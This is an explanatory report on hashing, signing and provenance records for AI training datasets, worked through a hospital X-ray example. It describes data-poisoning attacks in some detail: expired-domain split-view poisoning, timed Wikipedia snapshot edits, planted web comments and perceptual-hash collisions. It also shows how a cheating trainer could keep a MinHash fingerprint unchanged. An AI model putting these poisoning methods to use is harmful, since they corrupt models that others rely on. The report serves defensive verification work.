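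Few of the 1.8 million mismatches are likely to be malicious. Websites re-encode, crop and resize pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. If an attacker had taken over 0.01% of the list, or 330 pictures, those pictures would account for about one in every 5,500 mismatches.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching for domains where both the pictures and the owner had changed. In CC3M, a comparison by visual similarity found one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. Exact hashes flagged two more, but in both cases the same owner had briefly let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the pictures. In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures differed at least slightly from the originals nine months after release. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the domains involved and saw nothing malicious.

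### When the first copy is already poisoned

A matching hash shows that the picture or text has not changed since the maintainer hashed it, but does not rule out earlier tampering. For example, an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the regular snapshots that developers train on. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But an attacker can estimate when an article will be copied, because the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order at a fairly steady speed. If it reached an article five hours into the last snapshot, it will probably reach it about five hours into the next one.

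Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article would be copied into the snapshot, to within about 30 minutes in most cases. Roughly a third of reversions take more than an hour. From these figures, they estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and the estimate ignores measures such as blocking an attacker's address. Every later download would match the digest of the poisoned snapshot. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release.

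On other websites, an attacker may not need to time anything. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined text planted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters developers use to clean training data. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Any hash that a maintainer computes after the crawl would cover the planted comment along with the rest of the page.

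### Estimating overlap with MinHash

Counting the identical records in two datasets with exact hashes requires the full list of hashes for both. MinHash, a similarity hash, estimates the overlap from a much shorter summary of each dataset. It estimates Jaccard similarity, which is the number of records found in both datasets divided by the number found in at least one.

Suppose that dataset A contains X-rays r1 to r4 and dataset B contains r3 to r6. They share two of six X-rays, so their similarity is 2/6, or 33%. MinHash uses several hash functions, each of which gives every X-ray a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number in each dataset:

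| Function | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 | Smallest in A | Smallest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 29 | 66 | 17 | 29 |
| 2 | 71 | 38 | 12 | 95 | 44 | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 88 | 57 | 31 | 76 | 49 | 23 | 31 |
| 4 | 64 | 45 | 90 | 58 | 15 | 37 | 45 | 15 |

The lowest numbers agree for one function out of four, so the estimate is 25%. Each of the six X-rays is equally likely to get the lowest number overall, and the two datasets' lowest numbers agree only when that X-ray is in both, so the chance of agreement is exactly the Jaccard similarity. *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (2020) states this result in general form. With k functions, the typical error is at most 1/(2√k), so halving it takes four times as many functions.

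In May 2025 the security company Trail of Bits released a tool that applies this to training data. According to Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, the tool hashes each record, runs MinHash on the resulting set and outputs a fingerprint of 400 hashes. Two organisations can compare fingerprints without showing each other their data. Trail of Bits gives an error margin of about 5 percentage points, which is twice the typical error for 400 hash functions. In tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the tool estimated 52.5% similarity between the full training set and half of it (the true figure is 50%), and 13% between the test set and the combined training and test sets (the true figure is 14.28%).

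Datasig starts from an exact hash of each record, so it treats a re-encoded picture as a different record. If the hospital group saved all its X-rays again in another format, the estimated similarity between the old and new datasets would be about zero. Datasig can also easily miss small changes. If someone replaced 100 of the 1,000,000 records, the true similarity would be 99.98%, and the chance that all 400 hashes stayed the same would be 0.9998⁴⁰⁰, or about 92%.

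A cheating trainer could replace almost an entire dataset without changing its fingerprint. At most 400 records supply the minimums in a fingerprint, and everyone who wants to compare datasets has to know the random functions, so the hospital group could work out which records those are. It could keep those 400 from a clean dataset and replace the other 999,600 with forbidden ones. A forbidden record has only about a 0.04% chance of producing a new minimum, and the group could leave out the few that do. A verifier could prevent this by choosing new random functions after the group has committed to its data, but would then need evidence that the group ran them on the committed records.

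Keeping the hash functions secret may not prevent manipulation if the attacker can submit data and see the estimates. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) shows this for related summaries that estimate how many different items a set contains. The researchers submitted chosen sets, studied the answers, and built inputs whose estimates were off by 40%. *One Attack to Rule Them All* (2024) extends such attacks to broad classes of summaries, including MinHash designs. Both papers concern estimates of set size, so they do not directly show how well such attacks would work against similarity estimates.

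### Perceptual hashes

Perceptual hashes can match a picture to a re-encoded copy, which exact hashes can't. A simple one shrinks the picture to a few grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others. Squares with brightness 200, 90, 60 and 180 have an average of 132.5 and give 1001. Re-encoding might change them to 197, 92, 61 and 179, which still gives 1001. Practical versions use more bits and treat two pictures as the same if only a few bits differ. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes so that re-encoded copies can be matched.

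A very different picture with brightness 255, 0, 0 and 255 also gives 1001. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) describes how an attacker can add faint changes to a picture until its hash is close to a chosen value. If the hash function is a neural network, gradients show which pixels to change, and repeated trials can work for other kinds of hash function. In a split-view attack, the published list would give the attacker the value to aim for. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would save more of the data but would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

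Perceptual hashes can also match different pictures that nobody has tampered with. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports turning off a hash-based filter for documents and web interfaces because different pages with the same layout could have the same hash. Chest X-rays probably pose a similar problem, since they look much alike and the sign of disease may be a small patch. Perceptual matching is a reasonable way to choose which pictures to inspect when their exact hashes don't match, but accepting a picture without inspection still requires an exact match.

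### What publishers do in 2025 and 2026

Publishers can avoid relying on links that change by hosting the files themselves, where that is legal. *S1-MMAlign* (2026), a dataset of scientific figures, is on the Hugging Face Hub with a SHA-256 hash for each stored file. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps copies of its pictures because other people can change the content at open-web links. *ScatSpotter* (2024) uses addresses that contain a digest of the content, so a changed dataset gets a new address.

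Datasets are still distributed as lists of links, and checking downloads against the hashes is still optional. Re-LAION-5B, LAION's 2024 replacement for LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion links and relies on the hashes from 2023. LAION also used those hashes to remove links to suspected images of child abuse. Using more than 16 million hashes of known images and links from child-protection organisations, and a further list from Stanford, it found and removed 2,236 links without opening any images. Because the comparison was exact, it could have missed known images that someone had re-saved. LAION still offered a 467-gigabyte part of Re-LAION-5B in 2026, and Hugging Face counted 1,781 downloads of it in a month.

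*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, describes poisoning through expired domains as increasingly practical. The Apertus developers publish an inventory that gives the exact version, download script and processing steps for each image and audio source. But when a source is a list of links, specifying the version fixes the addresses but not the content that the websites return.

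A developer can fill this gap by keeping its own hashes. By default, img2dataset records the SHA-256 digest of every picture it downloads, before any resizing. If the developer builds a Merkle tree from these digests and publishes the root before training, it commits to the pictures it received, including those that no longer match the maintainer's hashes.

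## The metadata, signatures and timestamps that go with a hash

A digest is hard to use on its own. Suppose the regulator receives the hospital group's 64-character digest in an email. Its length fits SHA-256, SHA3-256 and BLAKE3, so the regulator can't tell which algorithm the group used. Nor can the regulator tell from the characters which records the group hashed, in what order or when. The group has to supply this information in a manifest. The regulator then needs a reason to believe that the manifest came from the group, and that the group didn't write a different one for somebody else.

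### A manifest for the hospital's records

Below is a short manifest for the training records, with invented values and shortened digests. The last column shows whether the regulator can check a field by recomputing it from the data or against other evidence, or has to take it on trust.

| Field | Value | How the regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | chest-xray-train, 2.1 | On trust |
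| Hash function | SHA-256 | Recomputation |
| Canonical form | Patient ID, label and image digest, each preceded by its length; sorted by ID; Merkle tree | Recomputation |
| Merkle root | 7d1f… | Recomputation |
| Record count | 1,000,000 | Recomputation |
| Parent dataset | chest-xray-archive 5.0, root 41be… | Recomputation |
| Code version | Git commit 5e0c… | Recomputation |
| Source | Imaging archives of 12 hospitals | Other evidence (archive logs) |
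| Collection dates | January 2019 to December 2024 | Other evidence (appointment records) |
| Licence | Research use, with patient consent | Other evidence (consent forms) |
| Split | Training | On trust |
| Labelling | Two radiologists, working separately | On trust |
| Signer | The group's data office | Other evidence (certificate) |
| Date of signing | 1 March 2026 | Other evidence (timestamp) |

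If the regulator has the records, it can put them into the canonical form, build the Merkle tree and compare the roots. A match confirms both the hash function and the canonical form, because a mistake in either would give a different root. A mismatch doesn't show which field is wrong, but the record count can help. If the regulator counts only 999,000 records, the transfer was probably incomplete.

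The regulator can also run the specified version of the code on the parent dataset and check whether it produces the same million records.

The version number is useful because two digests can't show which dataset came later. But the group assigns the number itself and could give the same one to two different datasets. The group also assigns the split labels. The regulator can compare record digests to check whether any test record also appears in the training set, but the manifest can't show which set the group actually trained on.

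A date inside an X-ray file is weak evidence of when a hospital took the picture, because the group wrote the files. Appointment records from a few of the hospitals would be more convincing. The regulator could also ask its own radiologists to check a sample of the labels. That would test whether the labels are right, but it wouldn't show who assigned them.

The manifest should explain why any field is empty. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, tells authors to state whether they do not know a missing value or are withholding it. Recipients may treat the document as incomplete if the author withholds something essential. The guidance is about software in general, but the distinction would matter to the hospital's regulator, who would react differently to a group that has lost its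 consent forms than to one that refuses to show them.

### The G7 list for AI systems

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have extended the idea to AI. They set out the concept in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), hosted by the German agency BSI. A detailed list followed in May 2026. The official French notice of it, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 13 May.

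In this list, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts information into seven clusters: the SBOM's own metadata, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The dataset cluster has ten elements:

- name
- description
- content
- identifier
- hash
- provenance
- statistical properties
- sensitivity
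- dependency relationship
- licence

The only example for the dataset hash is "The hash over the dataset file." This suits a dataset that comes as one archive, but it gives little guidance to a hospital group with a million separate X-rays or a developer who downloaded pictures from a list of links.

The list has separate elements for a model's version, timestamp, hash value and hash algorithm, with advice to choose an algorithm that an authority such as NIST has approved. It has no version, timestamp or algorithm element for datasets, and no element covers the canonical form. A developer could therefore fill in all ten dataset elements and still leave a regulator unable to reproduce the hash. The easiest remedy is to add the missing details to the dataset's description.

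CISA's general guidance, published two months later, doesn't close this gap, because a dataset is usually neither executable nor code. The guidance adds a hash value and a hash algorithm for every component, but it defines the value as the hash of an "executable component artifact" and lets authors leave out files that are not code.

The law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). The firm suggests that following the list could help organisations meet some of those duties. The G7 working group warns that an SBOM does not secure a supply chain unless people connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

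### Formats that can carry a dataset's digest

The G7 list doesn't specify a file format. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two widely used formats for software, and both now have fields for datasets. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is only for datasets. C2PA is a coalition that sets standards for signed credentials on photographs and other media. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply these credentials to training data.

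| Format | Place for the digest | Hash function | Digest required? | Link to parent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 list | "Dataset hash" | No element for it | No, the list is voluntary | "Dataset dependency relationship" |
| CycloneDX | `hashes`, in a component of type "data" | Named beside each digest | No | `pedigree` |
| SPDX 3 | `verifiedUsing` | Named beside each digest | No | Typed relationships |
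| Croissant 1.1 | `sha256`, for each file | Fixed by the field's name | No, but strongly recommended for versioned datasets | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` |
| C2PA | `hash`, for each file | Named in `alg` | For the signed asset itself, yes; for training data listed with a model, no | Ingredients |

In CycloneDX, a developer describing a model can either refer to a dataset that has its own entry or describe the dataset inline. Only the separate entry has a field for hashes, so a developer who describes the dataset inline has no obvious place to put one.

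The conformance rules in SPDX 3's *Dataset* profile require each dataset to have exactly one "declared" licence, which its creator states, and one "concluded" licence, which the author of the SPDX file believes applies. The rules do not mention a hash, so a dataset description can conform to the profile without one. The wider standard does provide for hashes, and a draft from ISO/IEC lists both the `verifiedUsing` property and a vocabulary of hash algorithms.

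MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) has required fields that include a dataset's name, description, licence, creator and publication date, but the version and hashes are optional. For "live" datasets, which keep growing, the specification advises publishers not to give hashes for files they still expect to update. In its example of stock prices with one file per year, a publisher in 2023 would hash the files up to 2022. The version number also stays the same as new prices are added, so a developer who wants to record which prices it used has to hash its own copy of the 2023 file.

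Because the field is named `sha256`, publishers don't have to state the algorithm, but they can still enter something else. The specification's examples give two different values for the same archive of translated sentences. One has 64 characters, the correct length for SHA-256, and the other has 40, the length of a SHA-1 digest. Several other examples have 32 characters, the length of an MD5 digest. In a 2024 Croissant file for DafnyBench, a dataset on Hugging Face, the field contains a link to a GitHub discussion. That entry describes a whole Git repository, so there was no single file to hash. Software that reads Croissant files should at least reject any `sha256` value that isn't 64 hexadecimal characters long.

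Croissant is the only one of these formats with a large published adoption figure for datasets. MLCommons reported in February 2026 that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata. Much of this metadata is generated automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation*, the site offers Croissant metadata for every dataset it can convert to Parquet. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many publishers have hashed their files or written down where the data came from.

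Version 1.1 of Croissant, released in January 2026, lets publishers record how they derived a dataset, a file or a single record, and which people or programs did the work. It also accepts standard codes for consent, such as "General Research Use". The hospital group could attach a code like this to its records, and a program could then check whether a proposed use is allowed. The result would depend on how the group had interpreted the consent forms.

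C2PA's guidance comes closest to the hospital's situation. It cites the 2021 paper by Stokes and colleagues on using signed manifests to protect against poisoned data, and builds on the same idea. The credential for a fine-tuned model lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and can include a hash of each. A dataset with many files gets a top-level credential listing the address and hash of each file, with separate lists for training, test and evaluation data. Ordinary text and binary files can't hold an embedded credential, so it is stored in a separate file next to the data.

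C2PA also points out that SPDX 2.3 files have no signature, so an attacker can alter the checksums in them. A Croissant file on an unprotected server has the same problem.

### How a signature ties the manifest to the group

Signing the hospital's manifest takes these steps:

1. The group saves the manifest as a file. From here on, its exact bytes matter.
2. Signing software puts the file into an envelope with a label for the type of content. It writes the length of the label and of the file in front of each, so that nobody can pass off the signed bytes as another kind of document.
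3. The software signs the result with the group's private key.
4. The group sends the regulator the manifest, the signature and a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the group.
5. The regulator checks that it trusts the authority, that the certificate names the hospital group, and that the signature is valid. It then recomputes the Merkle root.

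Anyone can get a certificate and produce a valid signature, so a "signature valid" message alone doesn't establish who signed. The recipient also has to check the name on the certificate, which is easy to overlook. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, advises recipients to decide which identities they trust before they check any signature.

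The coalition also recommends signing an artifact as soon as possible after it is finished, since an insider could alter it before it is signed. The hospital group should therefore sign the manifest when it exports the records. If it waited until the model was ready for release, the signature would not show what happened to the records during training.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses one signature for all the files in a model or dataset, so recipients don't have to match a separate signature to each file. The software hashes every file, writes the names and hashes into a manifest in canonical form, and signs the manifest. A recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the signed manifest. Someone who needs only one version of a model can check just that version's files, and the software can hash portions of very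 large files separately to save time.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog this way since March 2025. The coalition says the same approach would work for datasets once the software supports it.

The most vulnerable part of any such system is the private key. If the group keeps one key for years and it leaks, whoever has it can sign in the group's name. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. An employee logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and software on the employee's computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and expires after ten minutes. The software signs the manifest, deletes the private key and records the signature in a public log. Years later, the regulator can use the signing time from the log or a timestamping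 service to confirm that the certificate was valid when the manifest was signed.

This removes the need to guard a key, but anyone who takes over the employee's account can sign for the hospital group. The log entry, including the employee's email address, also stays public permanently. A hospital may prefer ordinary certificates for that reason, which OMS also supports.

### Statements that link data to a model

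The signed manifest identifies the records but doesn't mention the model. For that, the group needs a second statement. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model, and the hospital group could make all of them:

- An integrity claim gives the model's digest. The group attests that the file with digest e71a… is its X-ray model.
- A provenance claim describes how the model came about. The group attests that it produced the model by running certain code on certain inputs.
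- A property claim covers anything else, such as a test result. The group attests that the model found 91% of the pneumonia cases in a particular test set.

A dataset hash identifies the training data in the provenance claim and the test set in the property claim. Without the test set hash, "91%" could refer to any set of X-rays the group chose.

In-toto, an open framework for recording how people build software, has a standard layout for such claims. Each statement has a subject, which names one or more files by digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for provenance. Simplified, the hospital's statement would look like this:

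```
subject      xray-model.safetensors          sha256: e71a...

predicate    SLSA provenance
  inputs     chest-xray-train-2.1.manifest   sha256: 90b6...
             base-model.safetensors          sha256: 30c9...
             training code                   git commit: a52e...
  builder    the group's training cluster
  finished   9 March 2026
```

The statement identifies the dataset by the digest of its manifest file. If the group had put the Merkle root there instead, a program that reads "sha256" as the ordinary hash of a file would have reported an error. The manifest's digest also covers the licence, the record count and every other field, so changing any of them would change the digest. As with VAMP's linked manifests, the regulator can follow the digests from the model to the manifest, and from there to the records.

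How far the statement can be trusted depends on who wrote it, and SLSA's build levels reflect this. Level 1 only requires provenance to exist, so the hospital group could write whatever it liked. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to generate and sign the provenance, so the group's cloud provider would be vouching for the run. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate runs from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the customer's code. To forge a statement at this level, the group would have to break into the platform or get the provider's help.

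Provenance from a hosted platform is good evidence that the group had these records available during the run, and it is much harder to fake than the group's own statement. But the list of inputs may be incomplete, because SLSA treats it as a best effort even at level 3. If the group's training script downloaded another 50,000 X-rays halfway through the run, the provenance might not list them. The provenance also doesn't prove that the model was trained on the dataset, because the platform records only that it supplied the dataset to the run, and a script can open a dataset without training on it.

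### Fixing the date

The G7 list includes a timestamp for the SBOM, but this is only the author's own record of the last change. A trusted timestamp comes from a separate timestamping authority. The group sends the authority the digest of its signed manifest, and the authority adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. The authority never sees the manifest or any patient data. In the EU, courts presume that the date on a "qualified" timestamp from a supervised provider is accurate.

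A manifest with a timestamp of 1 March could be much older. To show that it isn't, the group can include a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's output from a public random number service. The manifest must then have been made between the release of that value and the timestamp, though the records in it can be of any age.

A timestamp also doesn't show whether the group made other manifests. On 1 March the group could have prepared twenty manifests with different selections of records, obtained a valid timestamp for each, and waited to see which one the regulator would prefer. The regulator would see one manifest with a valid token and have no reason to suspect that the other nineteen existed.

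### Public logs

An append-only log makes the other manifests visible. The operator keeps a Merkle tree of all entries, adds new entries only at the end, and regularly publishes a signed root. Major web browsers rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Sigstore uses one for signatures.

The regulator can use an inclusion proof to check that a manifest is in the log. A consistency proof shows that the operator hasn't rewritten earlier entries. Suppose the log had two entries when the regulator last looked, so its root was h12 (in the notation used earlier for the tree of four records). After two more entries, the root is H(1, h12, h34). The operator sends h34, and the regulator combines it with the h12 it saved. If the result matches the new root, the first two entries are unchanged.

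Suppose the hospital group shows the regulator a version 2.1 with 1,000,000 records, and shows a clinic that wants to buy the model a version 2.1 with 1,050,000. If the regulator and the clinic both insist on an inclusion proof, the group has to enter both manifests in the log. Anyone who searches the log for the group's name will find two entries with the same version number.

The log doesn't prevent the group from doing this, and it helps only if somebody checks it. If the entries show only a digest and a signer, the regulator will see two signatures and have to ask the group what each one covers. A group that signs under a second name may escape notice, unless regulators and customers accept only the name they know.

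The operator could cheat too, by keeping one log for the regulator and another for everyone else, and each would pass consistency checks. Some logs therefore use witnesses, outside organisations that countersign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If the regulator requires several countersignatures, the operator would need the witnesses' cooperation to maintain a second log.

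### What the law asks for

Disclosure laws require descriptions of training data but not hashes. California's AB 2013 lists twelve points that a developer's summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a general range is enough), the collection period, the date the developer first used the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information.

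Providers of general-purpose models must use the European Commission's July 2025 template for their public summaries, and it has no field for a hash either. They must name large public datasets, link to them where possible, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10% for larger companies). As with lists of pictures, the content behind a link or a domain can change after the developer collects it.

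Neither law's summary duty would cover the hospital group's model, which only labels X-rays and is neither generative nor general-purpose. Both duties may apply to the company that made the model it was built from. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for the authorities on high-risk systems, which include much medical software. This documentation must explain where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them, but again a written description is enough. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply an SBOM for products with digital elements. That law defines an SBOM in terms of software components, so a manufacturer can comply without listing any training data.

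Adding a digest to these summaries would be a small burden for developers. Many of them resist fuller disclosure because they regard their choice of data as a trade secret, but a competitor could learn almost nothing from a digest of a large dataset. Although the public can't check a digest without the data, an authority or a court that later obtained the data could use the digest to find out whether the developer had handed over the same dataset that it described when it released the model.

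## Keeping the record intact when data are filtered, merged or rewritten

A model rarely trains on the exact data that someone first hashed. For example, a hospital group might export its archive, remove names, drop duplicates and convert the rest into numbers, and every step produces new data with a new hash. A regulator who has hashes of the archive and the training files cannot tell from the hashes alone whether one dataset came from the other.

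### From the archive to a training batch

Suppose version 3.0 of the group's records adds the radiologist's written report to each X-ray. The table traces the data from export to training. The digests are invented.

| Step | What changes | Records afterwards | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Nothing yet | 1,060,000 | 63d0… |
| Name removal | Names disappear from the reports and from the corners of some X-rays | 1,060,000 | c817… |
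| Deduplication | Repeated records disappear | 1,000,000 | 0f4a… |
| Tokenization and resizing | Reports become lists of numbers, and X-rays shrink to one size | 1,000,000 | b95e… |
| Augmentation | Each X-ray gets a small random rotation and crop | 1,000,000 per pass | New for every pass |
| Batching | Software shuffles the records into groups of 32 | 1,000,000 per pass, in 31,250 batches | New for every pass |

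Ten passes of training use ten million slightly different X-rays, and the group is unlikely to store any of them. It makes more sense to hash the unaugmented files and record the random seed, so that the same software can reproduce the changes. Tan and colleagues say a signed training statement should also cover the sampling policy, which is how the software draws records from the dataset.

Deduplication is easier to check than the other steps because it doesn't change the records it keeps. If the group hashed each record separately, the regulator can confirm that all 1,000,000 hashes after deduplication were among the 1,060,000 before it. That doesn't show that the other 60,000 records were duplicates, and the group could have dropped awkward cases during this step. Name removal and tokenization change nearly every record, so almost no hashes from before and after those steps match.

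### A signed record for each stage

The group can bridge these gaps by signing a record of each stage, with digests of the input, the code and the output:

```
stage     name removal           stage     deduplication
input     63d0...                input     c817...
code      git commit 8b21...     code      git commit 8b21...
output    c817...                output    0f4a...
```

The output of name removal has the same digest as the input of deduplication, so the regulator can follow the data from one stage to the next. The digests also reveal any change to the files between stages, as in VAMP. In the *Poisoned Acoustics* design, each stage signs its output before the next stage reads it.

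When a pipeline merges several datasets, the records form a branching graph. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift from editable logs to graphs of this kind, in which each entry's hash also covers the hashes of the entries it came from. Changing any of the datasets, scripts, settings or weights behind the final entry would therefore change its hash.

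The same kind of link can connect different copies of one dataset. *Attestream* gives each customer a copy with its own hidden marks and therefore its own hash. The supplier and customer both sign a delivery record that links the copy's hash to the original's. Without that record, two customers who trained on the same data would appear to have used different datasets.

A stage record still depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. In *VeriX-Anon*, Daga and Ramu (2026) tested what a hash check misses when a company pays a cloud provider to anonymize its data. The provider had to group people with a decision tree so that each person looked the same as at least k − 1 others on details such as birth date and postcode. It returned the anonymized data and a hash of the tree.

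Daga and Ramu simulated one honest provider and three cheating ones on seven datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which each check gave the correct result.

| Provider | Hash of the tree | Planted records | Influence of attributes | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Drops 5% of the records | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Splits at random, invents a hash | 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
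| Splits at random, hashes its tree correctly | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The hash check caught only the provider that invented a hash. A provider that builds the wrong tree and hashes it correctly passes, because the hash identifies the tree but doesn't show how the provider built it. To catch dropped records, the data owner plants artificial records and exact duplicates beforehand and looks for them in the result. The third check compares how strongly each attribute influences a model's predictions before and after anonymization. The combined checks were right in 27 of the 28 cases with a threshold tuned to each dataset, and in 25 with one fixed threshold.

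### Running the stages again

A regulator who has the archive and the code can run name removal itself and compare the hash of the result with c817…. A match shows that this code produces this output from this input, regardless of who signed the record. This works only if the code is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output every time, so the group has to fix the random seeds and software versions. It also has to put the output into a canonical form, because parallel programs may write the same records in a different order.

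Rerunning the same code also repeats its bugs. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026), a proposed standard for publishing data, offers the alternative of comparing the code's output with that of a second program written independently for the same job. The standard does not guarantee that the source data are true, but it requires an independent attestation of the source when the data are regulated.

Data that arrive continuously need to be checked in smaller pieces. *MultiChain Blockchain Data Provenance for Deterministic Stream Processing with Kafka Streams* (2026) divides a stream of weather data into windows and publishes a Merkle root for each. An auditor can check any window by recomputing its root, without processing the whole stream.

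### What 714 public pipelines left out

A stage record is only as complete as its list of inputs, which programmers usually write by hand. To save time, DVC, the data-versioning tool, reruns a stage only if a declared input, a declared setting or the stage's definition has changed. Otherwise, it keeps the old output.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often such lists are incomplete. In October 2026 they collected 3,524 candidate projects and kept the 714 that had at least two stages and ten usable commits (saved versions of the project). They went through 38,083 commits in order and worked out which stages DVC would have rerun. A separate program scanned each stage's code for the modules it imports and the configuration files it names. They counted a result as stale if DVC would have kept it even though one of these files had changed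 in a way that could matter.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but it kept at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits and in 218 of the pipelines (31%). In the latest versions of the projects, 54% of the 3,969 stages that run Python code used undeclared local code, and 6% did not even declare their own main script.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 flagged commits by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, but the change likely altered the output in only 14. That suggests the problem affects the output in about 1.2% of all commits. The true rate could be higher, because the program can't detect every file that code opens while running. Companies' pipelines may also have a higher or lower rate, since many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments.

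One of the affected pipelines estimates home values for property assessment in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of setting a minimum of 1. Statistics on how evenly the model values different homes depend on that line, but DVC would have kept the old statistics because nobody had declared the script as an input. The replay showed stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers declared their scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

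The same gap could affect the hospital group's name removal. Suppose the script reads a list of surnames from a file that nobody declared as a dependency, and an employee adds 3,000 surnames to it. DVC detects no change and keeps the old output, with the 3,000 names still in the reports. The stage record looks complete, since the input, script and output all match their digests and the signature is valid. If the regulator reruns the stage with the new list, the output will have a different digest.

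Stricter signature checks can still miss stale results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check that verifies who signed each result, when, and for which inputs. It blocked eight of nine staged manipulations, while a check of signatures alone blocked three. But when they ran their check on the real project histories, it approved all 1,237 commits with stale results.

Automatically adding imported code to the declared inputs reduced the share of commits with stale results from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that DVC had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. If a result also counts as stale after any change to the files that list a project's software packages, 13.2% of commits had a stale result under DVC's rule. A stage record should therefore include a digest of the software environment.

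The researchers also tried to rerun 40 flagged cases that looked likely to work offline. Only three finished and gave the same output on both runs of the older version. In one of those three, the newer version gave a different output because someone had added 13 features to an undeclared settings file. Four other cases gave different outputs on two runs of the same version. Most of the rest failed because of missing files, missing packages or code errors. A regulator that plans to rely on reruns should first ask the trainer to demonstrate one from a clean copy.

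### Tracing one record to its sources

A stage record covers a whole dataset, so it cannot show which training records came from a particular patient. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a program that links each record to its sources. A programmer adds one function call where the pipeline writes each record. The program then hashes the record with SHA-256 and stores the digest with a list of the record's sources in the first layer of an index. The second layer holds each source's file path, licence and year, and the third holds the authors.

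To find where a training record came from, the program hashes it, looks up the digest and follows the links to the authors. It can also list all of an author's records. The hospital group could enter patients as the authors.

Tokenized files need a different method, because software usually joins the documents into one series of numbers and discards information about their authors. OriginBlame stores the length of each document in order. If the first three documents have 120, 80 and 200 tokens, the third occupies positions 201 to 400.

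Xue tested the program on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. It slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's datasets library and by 2.1% to 19.0% with Datatrove, another data-processing library. On source code from the Linux kernel, the slowdown with Datatrove reached 41.2%. Listing all of one author's records took about 80 milliseconds on the full Wikipedia set.

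The benefit is greater for people who contributed less. In a set of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99. A developer who knew only that this person appeared in the dataset would have to discard all 10,000 pages, or 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 pages, the factor was only 1.3. Each record in this test came from a single page, so a plain list of pages and contributors would have worked just as well. The kernel test is better evidence for finer links. In a set of 1,000 files, deleting every file with code by Linus Torvalds would have removed nine times as many lines as necessary.

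OriginBlame cannot add links to a dataset retroactively, and it records only the original source and the final record, not the stages in between. Its index consists of plain text files that the developer can edit. An auditor would want a signed digest of the index as well as the stage records.

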